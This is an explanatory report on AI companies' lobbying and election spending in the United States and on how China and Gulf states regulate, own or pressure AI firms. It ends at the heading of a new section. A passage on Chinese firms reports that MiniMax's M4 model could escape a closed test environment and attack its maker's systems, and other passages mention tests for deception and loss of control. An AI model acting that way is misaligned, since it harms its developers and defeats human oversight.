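Lobbying is less visible than election spending and, for the largest companies, involves more money. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to figures from the campaign group Issue One reported by KERA News. That is almost twice what Leading the Future's side spent on the 2026 congressional races, though some of the lobbying concerned subjects other than AI, such as privacy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* instead counted what lobbying firms earned from AI-related work for all their clients, almost $130 million in 2025. The two totals overlap, so they can't be added together.

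The companies that make only AI still spend much less on lobbying than the older technology giants. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million and Alphabet $4.1 million, according to the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of these companies. In the second quarter, Anthropic, the company asking for more regulation, spent $1.97 million and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, both records (Quartz, 2026).

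Research on political spending by other industries has found mixed results. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In three cases out of four, donations had no significant effect or seemed to move votes against the donors' interests. Those studies predate super PACs and covered donations limited to a few thousand dollars. Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy bills found that lobbying changed a bill's chance of passing very slightly, yet earned companies an average return of more than 130% because so much money depended on the bills.

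Donations also help people get meetings with senior officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local supporters. The group told a random selection of the offices that the supporters were donors, and senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to meet them.

Lobbyists can change details of a law that few voters would notice. In June 2023 Time published documents showing that OpenAI had argued to EU officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk. The text that the European Parliament approved that month did not automatically classify them as high-risk. Others had made the same argument, so OpenAI's own influence is uncertain.

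Neither lobbying nor campaign money has yet won the industry its main goal in Washington, a federal override of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. Leading the Future launched the next month, and later Republican attempts to override state laws also failed. Steve Scalise, then House majority leader, told CNBC in July 2026 that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", but his party lost its majority four months later.

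### A divided industry

AI companies and their staff now fund opposing campaigns, which tests Callander's idea that a politically divided industry is easier to regulate. The split makes it less risky for politicians to propose limits, since those attacked by Leading the Future can expect help from Public First. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's support.

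OpenAI has also moved closer to its rival's position. In June it said that no outside political group spoke for it, and it had by then begun to support stronger state laws and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, said that pressure from his network had made OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future. But the White House had become more interested in regulating frontier models over the same months, which gave OpenAI another reason to change its position.

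Some of the pressure came from inside OpenAI, where employees criticised Brockman's donation. In July a group of them said they would give more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance. Callander's proposal to keep parts of the industry in separate companies would not create this kind of split, which depends on employees willing to oppose their own managers.

The companies disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Both networks accept some rules, and Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Their competition has also brought more money into politics. Kovacevich believes Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's campaign for state laws. There is little sign that this competition has taught voters much about the technology. The New York advertisements focused more on Bores's character and donors than on what an AI model might do.

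When the industry is split, officials also have reason to be careful about the side that wants regulation. Callander's warning about companies that lobby for standards suited to their own methods applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI, because a testing rule modelled on what Anthropic already does would cost it little.

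## What can China and similar states make AI companies do?

China's Cyberspace Administration licenses AI services for the Chinese public, polices the transfer of data abroad and can order products off the market without a court's approval, as Stan explains in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026). Officials can also influence a company from within, through the Communist Party and small state shareholdings. A Chinese AI company has little hope of stopping a regulator in court, and it can't pay for advertisements against a legislator who wants to regulate it.

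### Rules before and after release

China started with a register of algorithms. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people has had to file details of it within ten working days of starting the service. Because companies can file after launch, the register mainly helps officials find out which algorithms are in use and whom to call when something goes wrong.

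China applies a stricter procedure to generative AI under its Interim Measures of August 2023, which the law firm White & Case calls the country's first specific regulation on such services. A company must pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

The assessment deals mostly with content. A technical document from February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, listed 31 risks, including breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy. Companies had to put at least 1,000 test questions to a model and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. In the introduction, companies were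 asked to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological weapons, but the document set no test or pass mark for any of these.

The 2023 measures also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a model with strong hacking skills and use it internally without passing the assessment. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China already has a release gate for a model like Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. Officials can hold back a public service, but the 2024 tests would have given them little evidence of whether the underlying model could break into a power station's computers.

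Labelling rules apply once a service is running. Since September 2025, companies have had to put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, sound and video that might mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's data. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. The rules are meant to stop deception and rumours, and they help officials trace where content came from.

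### Influence inside the company

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law obliges firms to accommodate it. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the party organisation usually has no formal vote, but it runs political study sessions and gives officials a regular contact among the staff. Outsiders can rarely tell how much it affects business decisions.

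A small state shareholding can carry more formal power. In April 2021 a company partly owned by a fund of the Cyberspace Administration bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary for 2 million yuan, then about $300,000. The stake came with one of three seats on the subsidiary's board, whereas an ordinary investor with 1% would have almost no say. People often call such stakes *golden shares*. Their main purpose is to control content, since the subsidiary holds licences for ByteDance's Chinese video and news services.

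Officials can also withhold licences. China approved no new video games between July 2021 and April 2022, and a studio without approval can't legally charge Chinese players. Data rules give officials similar power over companies that want foreign capital. Since February 2022, an internet platform with personal data on more than a million users has needed a cybersecurity review before it can list its shares abroad.

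### The campaign of 2020 to 2023

The Chinese government showed its power over private technology companies in a campaign that began with Ant Group. Jack Ma, who controlled Ant and had founded the online retailer Alibaba, told a conference in Shanghai on 24 October 2020 that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. Ant was about to raise around $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing the next day.

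Officials had reasons besides the speech to be concerned. Ant arranged loans to consumers, but banks and other investors supplied about 98% of the money and would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. Draft rules that regulators published on the day of the summons would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of such joint loans themselves. Still, officials had let Ant prepare the sale for months before stopping it at the last moment.

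Fines followed, for different offences:

| Company | Official reason | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Alibaba** | Forcing merchants to sell only on its platform | 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), April 2021 |
| **Meituan**, a food delivery company | Forcing restaurants into exclusive deals | 3.4 billion yuan ($530 million), October 2021 |
| **Didi**, a ride-hailing company | Illegal handling of personal data | 8.0 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), July 2022 |
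| **Ant** | Breaches of financial and consumer protection rules | 7.1 billion yuan ($985 million), July 2023 |

Didi lost far more than its fine. It raised $4.4 billion by listing in New York on 30 June 2021, although Chinese officials had reportedly urged it to wait. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration opened a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, a month before regulators fined it.

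Investors seem to have feared uncertainty more than the penalties. Alibaba's American shares fell 13% the day regulators announced their investigation in December 2020. They rose 9% on the first trading day after regulators fined the company 4% of its 2019 sales in China. In July 2021 the government also banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, and listed tutoring companies lost most of their value within days.

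Alibaba was worth more than $850 billion in October 2020 and less than $200 billion two years later. The Hang Seng Tech index, which tracks Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong, lost about three-quarters of its value between February 2021 and October 2022. Venture capital investment in China roughly halved between 2021 and 2022. The campaign was only one cause. Lockdowns, a property slump, higher American interest rates and the threat of removal from American stock exchanges also hurt these companies.

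The easing began in March 2022, when Vice Premier Liu He promised a quick end to the campaign and policies to support the markets. The Hang Seng Tech index rose 22% in a day. Regulators resumed licensing new games the next month, and Didi's app returned to the app stores in January 2023. When regulators fined Ant that July, they said they had corrected most of the problems in technology companies' financial businesses. Ma had given up control of Ant by then. The company offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, a quarter of its value before the failed listing. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met a group of entrepreneurs that included Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek.

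The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued in *High Wire* (2024) that the campaign fits a recurring pattern in which Chinese agencies leave a growing industry alone for years, act harshly and all at once after a signal from the leadership, and then ease off when the damage becomes clear. The campaign is therefore good evidence that China's leaders can stop a company, but not that they supervise companies closely in ordinary times.

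### What China has done to AI companies since 2025

Chinese officials have treated AI companies more gently than they once treated Alibaba, and have intervened mostly to keep technology in China. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The order was meant to create demand for Chinese chips, though it could have slowed the work of Chinese AI companies, which were short of computing power.

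One example is Manus, whose AI agents carry out tasks such as research and coding on their own. Its parent company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought it in late December for more than $2 billion.

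Chinese authorities soon opened an inquiry. Meta said the purchase "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete whatever they had made with it since Meta took over. By September the founders had regained control, but it was still unclear who would own the company. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions the Chinese technology company Tencent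 as a possible largest shareholder.

Both the buyer and the seller had their headquarters outside China. But Meta may have given way partly because it earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China, who mostly use its services to reach foreign customers. The order left Manus's products on the market. Beijing objected to an American company owning the technology and employing the people who built it, and did not claim that the agents were too dangerous to release.

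Travel restrictions have the same purpose. China has long controlled foreign trips by people such as nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, both private companies, also needed permission to go abroad. By late September some executives' spouses and children needed it too, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, adds that this is not a complete travel ban and may not apply to every restricted employee's family.

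Border rules that came into force on 15 September give part of this policy a published legal basis. They let officials stop a citizen from leaving the country if that person has endangered industrial or technological security by breaking rules on exporting or importing technology (ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026)). The reported approval system goes further because it covers people who have broken no rule. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that officials can define security offences vaguely and easily change the definition (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

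The Cyberspace Administration has also investigated leading AI developers. On 10 September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of passing their customers' requests to its model Claude and collecting the answers. According to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, the regulator summoned all seven, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because Anthropic's examples suggested that those two had sent it sensitive user data. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges with Claude, Stan notes, but was not the focus. The inquiry was still open in late September, and the regulator had not decided on any penalty.

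### Has China stopped a dangerous model?

Sorting these measures by purpose shows how few of them concern the dangers of frontier AI:

| Measure | Main purpose | Can officials enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and security assessment | Content control | Yes, by keeping a service off the market |
| Labelling, with action in 2026 against apps such as Jimeng AI | Content control | Yes |
| Ban on virtual partners for minors | Child protection | Yes |
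| Party committees and golden shares | Political and content control | Mostly informally |
| Pressure not to buy an Nvidia chip | Industrial policy | Informally |
| Undoing the sale of Manus | National security and industrial policy | Yes |
| Travel approval for AI staff | National security and industrial policy | Yes |
| Inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot | Data security | Yes, though with no known penalty so far |
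| National AI safety frameworks and test benchmarks | Includes frontier safety | No |

Chinese officials and their advisers take the dangers of frontier AI seriously. In 2025 China's most influential AI standards body published a second version of its safety framework. Sheehan and Singer examined it in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) and found growing concern about people misusing open-source models and about humans losing control of AI. In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In July Xi spoke publicly about losing control of AI, for the first known time according to DigiChina's *Forum*. One contributor there doubted that Xi meant what AI safety researchers mean by losing control.

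None of this kept a powerful model off the market. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's best public model in a ranking of coding ability. Kimi K3 is an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make it work and run it without Moonshot's supervision. The next day, in the same speech in which he warned about AI, Xi urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026). According to Tech Policy Press, open release helps Chinese start-ups attract investors and staff, and suits companies that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, says the government sees open models as a hedge against American chip controls and a way to spread Chinese technical standards.

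Chinese officials have considered restricting exports of some AI models. In July the commerce ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending model weights and training data abroad, according to the Sinica Podcast. New export controls followed in October, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded that they did not end open-weight releases. Such limits could slow the spread of a dangerous model, but companies in China could still build and use it.

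By late 2026 some Chinese companies were restricting their own models. MiniMax found that its new model M4 could discover serious flaws in software, escape from a closed test environment and attack the company's own systems. The company removed some abilities from the public version and offered them only to a few approved research institutions in China. DeepSeek also published a policy with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) presents these as steps taken by the companies, but it appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper that might not report a private instruction from a regulator.

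There is no public record of China ordering a company to stop or delay a model because it was too capable. The clearest case in 2026 of a government holding back a frontier model was in the United States, where OpenAI restricted a release in June at the Trump administration's request. Chinese officials may have made similar requests in private. They may also have seen less need to, because Chinese models trailed American ones and only recently gained abilities like M4's. But China's most forceful interventions in AI, over Manus and staff travel, aim to keep skilled people and technology in the country. If they work, Chinese companies will be better able to build powerful models.

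This could change if China gives its safety frameworks legal force. In November 2026 officials described plans for safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, but gave no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). Rules on development would close the gap that lets a laboratory use a dangerous model internally. China's highest court has been cautious about compensation, requiring someone harmed by AI software to show that the provider was at fault, though developers owe more care when a system is more autonomous (Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*).

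### Governments that own the companies

Gulf rulers rarely need to coerce their countries' leading AI companies because they own or chair them. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and AI models, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. The national AI authority also reports to him as prime minister. In the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser, chairs the AI company G42, the investment fund MGX and the council that sets AI policy in Abu Dhabi. MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

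A state that is an owner of a company can get information about it that a regulator would have to request, and can replace its managers or cancel a project without passing a law. But a strict limit would reduce the return on the state's investment. Neither country is known to have stopped one of these companies from building or releasing a model on safety grounds.

The strict limits on what the Gulf companies can build come from the US government. The companies depend on American chips, which they can't import without a licence, so a ruler who orders G42 to build a larger model needs American consent to supply the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before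 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

### Where the power runs out

A government can only stop a danger it knows about. The Cyberspace Administration licenses DeepSeek's chatbot and is responsible for preventing illegal transfers of data abroad, yet it opened its inquiry after an American competitor published evidence of the problem. The agency also relies heavily on companies to test their own models. MiniMax's staff discovered that M4 could attack the company's systems, but a company less willing to publish the finding might have told nobody. Fear of punishment could make this worse, because managers who expect officials to halt a release have a reason not to look for alarming results.

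Companies can also relocate to escape government pressure, but this doesn't always work. Moving to Singapore did not protect Manus, which had already built its product and team in China. Other founders may respond by leaving sooner. Bloomberg thought the travel rules could force ambitious specialists to choose between staying in China and going abroad early in their careers (relayed by InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026)). A researcher who starts a company in California has no Chinese staff, licences or data for officials to threaten.

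A government can keep people in the country more easily than it can keep AI models there. Chinese regulators could order Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3 from its website and app, but they couldn't delete the copies that people abroad have already downloaded. They can stop an open-weight model from spreading only before its release, when they know least about what it can do.

China's government also depends on private companies for the abilities it wants. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and many of the country's leading AI specialists learned their skills at private companies. Officials can forbid these people to travel or sell their companies, but can't force them to come up with good ideas. The state could take over the laboratories, but that might end the freedom and high pay that attracted their best researchers.

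## Do governments without competitive elections also give way to growth?

China softened its first rules for generative AI in 2023, during an economic slump, even though its leaders don't face competitive elections. Its reasons for doing so are a good test of the common argument that governments able to give firms orders are free of the pressure that makes elected politicians go easy on AI companies.

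### Why unelected rulers want growth

People who can't vote against a government can still protest or stop cooperating with it. Rulers who have promised prosperity have reason to worry about unemployment, which was above 20% among young people in China in June 2023. Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Communist Party draws its legitimacy from economic growth, social stability and nationalism.

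Governments also need revenue. Chinese local governments' income from selling rights to use land fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to about 4.9 trillion in 2024, after the property market slumped. A city that has lost this income has good reason to court companies that pay taxes and hire well-paid staff.

Growth also pays for weapons, and a government that fears a foreign rival may want advanced industry whether or not it raises living standards. American limits on chip exports intensified the rivalry over AI, and Zhang thinks this made the Chinese government less willing to regulate AI strictly.

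Unelected rulers also have reason to fear growth. A new industry can make entrepreneurs rich and influential, and social media makes it easier to organise a protest. This may be why China's government encourages AI companies to expand but tightly controls the content of their products.

### Promotion in place of election

Chinese local leaders owe their jobs to superiors in the party. If those superiors promote people who deliver growth, a provincial governor could feel much the same pressure as an elected one.

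In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou studied how economic growth affected the careers of 254 party secretaries and governors in 28 Chinese provinces between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's time in office mattered more than growth in any one year.

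Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu reached the opposite conclusion in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012). They collected biographies of Central Committee members and estimated each member's rank at the five party congresses from 1982 to 2002. They found no evidence at any of these congresses that leaders rose in rank because their provinces had grown quickly. Ties to top leaders, education and the amount of revenue a province collected did help.

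The studies measured different things, since a governor can move to a better job without rising much in the party. Li and Zhou's result could also arise if the party sends its favourites to provinces that are already growing fast. But even if Shih and colleagues are right, officials have a reason to protect large companies, because those companies pay a lot of tax.

In China, growth may matter most to the careers of lower-level officials. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan found in 2018 that economic performance was more closely linked to promotion among county leaders than among provincial ones. All of this research uses data from before Xi Jinping took power in 2012, and in 2013 the Communist Party's personnel department told officials not to judge local leaders mainly by economic output.

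Local officials' careers probably affect AI policy most where cities hand out land, subsidies and computing power. Shenzhen and Shanghai both passed regulations to promote their AI industries in 2022. A city of 14 million people has 1% of China's population, so it would suffer only a small part of the harm from a nationwide accident, but it would receive most of the local jobs and taxes. The national regulator in Beijing has less reason to put local gains ahead of national risks when it decides whether to let a chatbot launch.

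### What China softened in 2023

China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the government issued the final version on 10 July. The comparison below uses English translations of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023), and the final version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023).

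| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| **Security assessment before launch** | Required for every service offered to the public | Required only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| **AI not offered to the public** | Arguably covered | Expressly exempt |
| **Accuracy of output** | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
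| **Training data** | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve data in these respects |
| **Forbidden output** | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Providers must act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
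| **Misuse by customers** | Providers must suspend or end service, even for breaches of business ethics | Providers must act only on illegal use and may start with a warning, but must keep records and report it |
| **Customer data** | No profiling of users | No ban on profiling, but a new ban on collecting unnecessary personal information |
| **Overreliance and addiction** | Providers must protect all users | Providers must protect minors |
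| **Fines where other laws set no penalty** | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though officials can order a service to stop |
| **Political content** | Output must reflect "Socialist Core Values" | Providers must uphold these values, and the list of banned content now includes harm to the nation's image |

Most of the softening turned a duty to achieve a result into a duty to make an effort. For example, a provider whose chatbot gave the wrong date for a battle would have broken the draft rules, but it would break the final rules only if it had done too little to prevent such mistakes.

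No company could have guaranteed that a chatbot's answers were always true, so even a regulator that didn't care about growth might have changed that clause. As with the EU's missing standards, a technical problem and the wish for growth were both reasons for a milder rule. But technical difficulty doesn't explain why the government dropped the ban on profiling and a fine of up to about $14,000.

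Zhang treats the exemption for AI not offered to the public as a major concession. It may have been a smaller one, because the draft's Chinese wording can also be read as applying only to products that serve the public. If so, the final text mainly clarified an ambiguity that would have worried laboratories and investors.

The Cyberspace Administration wrote the draft, but seven agencies signed the final text, including the economic planning commission and the ministries of science and industry. The final text added clauses encouraging companies to share computing resources and promising wider access to public data. Zhang infers that officials who wanted to develop AI had prevailed over those who wanted strict controls. That is plausible, but the agencies negotiated in private, so outsiders cannot check what persuaded them.

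The timing supports Zhang. The campaign against technology companies had wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value, and investors were wary of putting money into Chinese AI. Two months after finishing the AI rules, the Cyberspace Administration proposed looser rules on sending data abroad, following complaints from businesses. China relaxed several costly limits at once during a slump, which suggests that states that can give firms orders are not free of economic pressure.

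Chinese companies can also lobby, even though they have no election campaigns to fund. The first draft of China's E-Commerce Law contained eight detailed provisions on protecting data. According to Zhang, legislators dropped most of them after intensive lobbying by technology companies.

### The general AI law

In both 2023 and 2024, China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing for the national legislature. Its 2025 plan left the draft out, according to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The law still had no timeline that May, according to a note by the research firm Trivium China (*Still no timeline for an AI Law*, 2025).

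Legislators made a smaller change instead. In October 2025 they added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It supports research and makes a general commitment to safety, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025). The amendment took effect in January 2026.

Chinese authorities then returned to the idea of a general AI law. In March 2026 the head of the legislature's Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation (MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026)). In May the State Council said it would speed up comprehensive legislation for AI's "healthy development". In its plan, as quoted by the state newspaper Legal Daily (2026), the Standing Committee asked the responsible bodies to study and draft such legislation but did not say when legislators would consider it.

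China still had no dedicated national AI law on 3 November, when an official from the planning commission again promised faster work, the business news outlet Caixin (2026) noted. Three days later the Standing Committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption and activities in Antarctica, and ratified an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among the measures adopted.

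Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended this order in an interview with Legal Daily. Zhi argued that AI differs so much between industries that a single law could end up as a set of vague principles, so legislators should regulate particular uses first and write a general law once they understand the technology. This resembles Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws in the United States. But Zhi also wanted legislation to emphasize support for innovation and remove obstacles to AI's development. The desire for growth and uncertainty about the technology may both have contributed to the delay, and it isn't clear from the published plans which mattered more.

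The EU passed a general AI law and then voted publicly to postpone part of it. China postponed its law before passing it, so a count of retreats from enacted laws would include the EU's delay but not China's.

### Lenience and sudden severity

Zhang argues that most Chinese AI regulation is lenient because the state has so much to gain from the industry. The government that makes AI policy also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so a strict rule could reduce the value of its own investments. Zhang also thinks that harms such as job losses and breaches of privacy have not yet threatened political stability, whereas a chatbot that criticises the party might. As a result, the state controls information tightly but has mild rules on most other matters.

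In this account, a law also shows investors what the government intends. Speeches supporting AI are easy to make, and different agencies often send conflicting messages, but they have to agree on a law. The final rules were milder than the draft, which gave investors better evidence of the government's intentions than another speech could. Still, the rules were only interim, and the government could easily change them, which weakened the signal.

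Zhang attributes the swings between neglect and severity seen in the technology campaign to the way Chinese officials answer to their superiors. When the leadership wants growth, a regulator who obstructs a favoured industry risks trouble, so agencies do little. When the leadership signals that it wants control, officials prove their loyalty by acting quickly. About a week after the draft lending rules of November 2020, regulators published draft competition guidelines for internet platforms. Banking, data and education agencies took the two drafts as a sign of a new policy and started their own actions.

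This pattern could be dangerous with AI. Zhang expects Chinese leaders to act decisively once a risk is obvious, because failing to do so would damage their legitimacy. But harm from an advanced model may be irreversible by the time it is obvious to them. A contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* similarly writes that the state often delays sweeping intervention until problems are highly visible, and warns that sharp swings in policy frighten investors and entrepreneurs.

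Zhang extended the argument to the United Arab Emirates in a 2024 article for Project Syndicate. China and the Emirates both have laws on privacy and intellectual property, but Zhang thinks officials enforce them loosely because developing AI often takes priority. For example, Emirati companies have trained models on anonymised health data from hospitals. Zhang doesn't compare enforcement in the two countries with enforcement in democracies, so this is weaker evidence than the changes to the Chinese rules.

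Others see China's rules as substantial. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has argued that American policymakers could learn from these rules, because Chinese regulators write them for particular uses of AI and revise them as they learn. Zhang accepts that China was the first country to require a security assessment before certain AI services could launch. Officials told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT, and Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store in 2023.

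The technical document of February 2024 restored some of the precision that the final rules had lost, by setting test questions and pass marks. Enforcement has continued since Zhang wrote. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration said the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other AI products. In April 2026 it and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions that treat emotional dependence on a chatbot as a risk in its own right. A University of Cologne blog describes them as the first national rules of their kind.

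The rules on companions are better evidence against Zhang than the removal of foreign chatbots. Keeping ChatGPT out of China protects the party's control of information and helps Chinese competitors, but Chinese companies may lose some of their most devoted customers by reducing emotional dependence. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 is also the first to include AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), although a plan doesn't bind a company as a rule does.

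"Selective" probably describes Chinese regulation better than "lenient". Officials have put real burdens on companies to control political content and, more recently, to protect users. They have been much less strict about how companies build powerful models, which is where limits would slow the industry most.

### When the state is the customer

Governments have another reason to want a strong AI industry if they use its products to stay in power. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied this in China's market for facial recognition. They used news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of political unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests and threats of boycotts. They matched these with records of almost 3 million government purchases and new software registered by 7,837 facial recognition companies.

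Police and other security agencies bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest in their area. That alone doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a booming city might have both more protests and more money to spend on technology. To address this, the economists repeated the analysis using only the unrest that local weather would predict, since a storm can keep protesters at home but is unlikely to change how much software the police want for any other reason. The results were similar.

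The police purchases also seemed to curb protests. Weather that usually brings out protesters led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so it is less likely that those places had less unrest simply because they were richer or better run.

Beraja and colleagues also studied how the contracts affected companies. They counted a contract as politically motivated if a security agency signed it after a quarter with above-median unrest. Two years after its first such contract, a company had produced about 10 more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 48.6%. Some of this software was for commercial customers. Companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Security contracts led to more new software than other government contracts signed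 in the same high-unrest places, so good connections with local officials are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Companies without contracts did not appear to suffer.

These numbers are limited evidence because Beraja and colleagues inferred political motives from the timing of contracts and, as they acknowledge, most of the new products were small advances. They don't conclude that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its success in AI comes mainly from repression. Images from police cameras are also much more useful to a facial recognition company than to a chatbot developer.

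The study also doesn't measure regulation, so it can't show that buying AI made officials more lenient. It shows that a strict limit on facial recognition would deprive the Chinese police of a tool that helps them prevent protests. Democracies buy advanced technology too, and Beraja and colleagues cite the American military research that led to the internet. But a democratic government that used facial recognition against its opponents could face a lawsuit or lose an election over it. The EU has banned most uses of the technology in public spaces.

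### Which pressures need elections?

China's leaders have sometimes accepted heavy economic losses to pursue another goal. They kept strict Covid lockdowns through most of 2022, when the economy grew by about 3% against a target of around 5.5%. Their limits on borrowing by property developers helped start a slump that lasted for years. Many elected governments would have struggled to survive either policy. These cases are the best support for the claim that directing states are freer to impose limits, because their rulers don't face voters on a fixed date while the economy is weak.

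Governments without competitive elections still can't ignore the economy or the public indefinitely. China dropped most of its lockdown rules in December 2022, shortly after protests in several cities. The following summer, during an economic slump, it softened its draft AI rules before they took effect. In 2026 the White House similarly shortened its proposed review of new models because of worries about competitiveness.

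Both kinds of government therefore worry about lost revenue, unemployment and foreign rivals. Elected politicians also have to raise money for campaigns, and they face an opposition party ready to blame them for a recession. In China, officials are judged by their superiors instead of by voters, and they have a stake in the industry regardless of public opinion because the state invests in it and buys from it.

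Elections can also put pressure on AI companies, as when American voters rejected data centres in November 2026. Chinese residents have occasionally stopped an unpopular project by protesting, as in 2007, when the city of Xiamen gave up a planned chemical plant. But they took a much greater personal risk than voters do, and they could not replace the officials who had approved the plant.

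## How far have democracies used direct control over AI companies?

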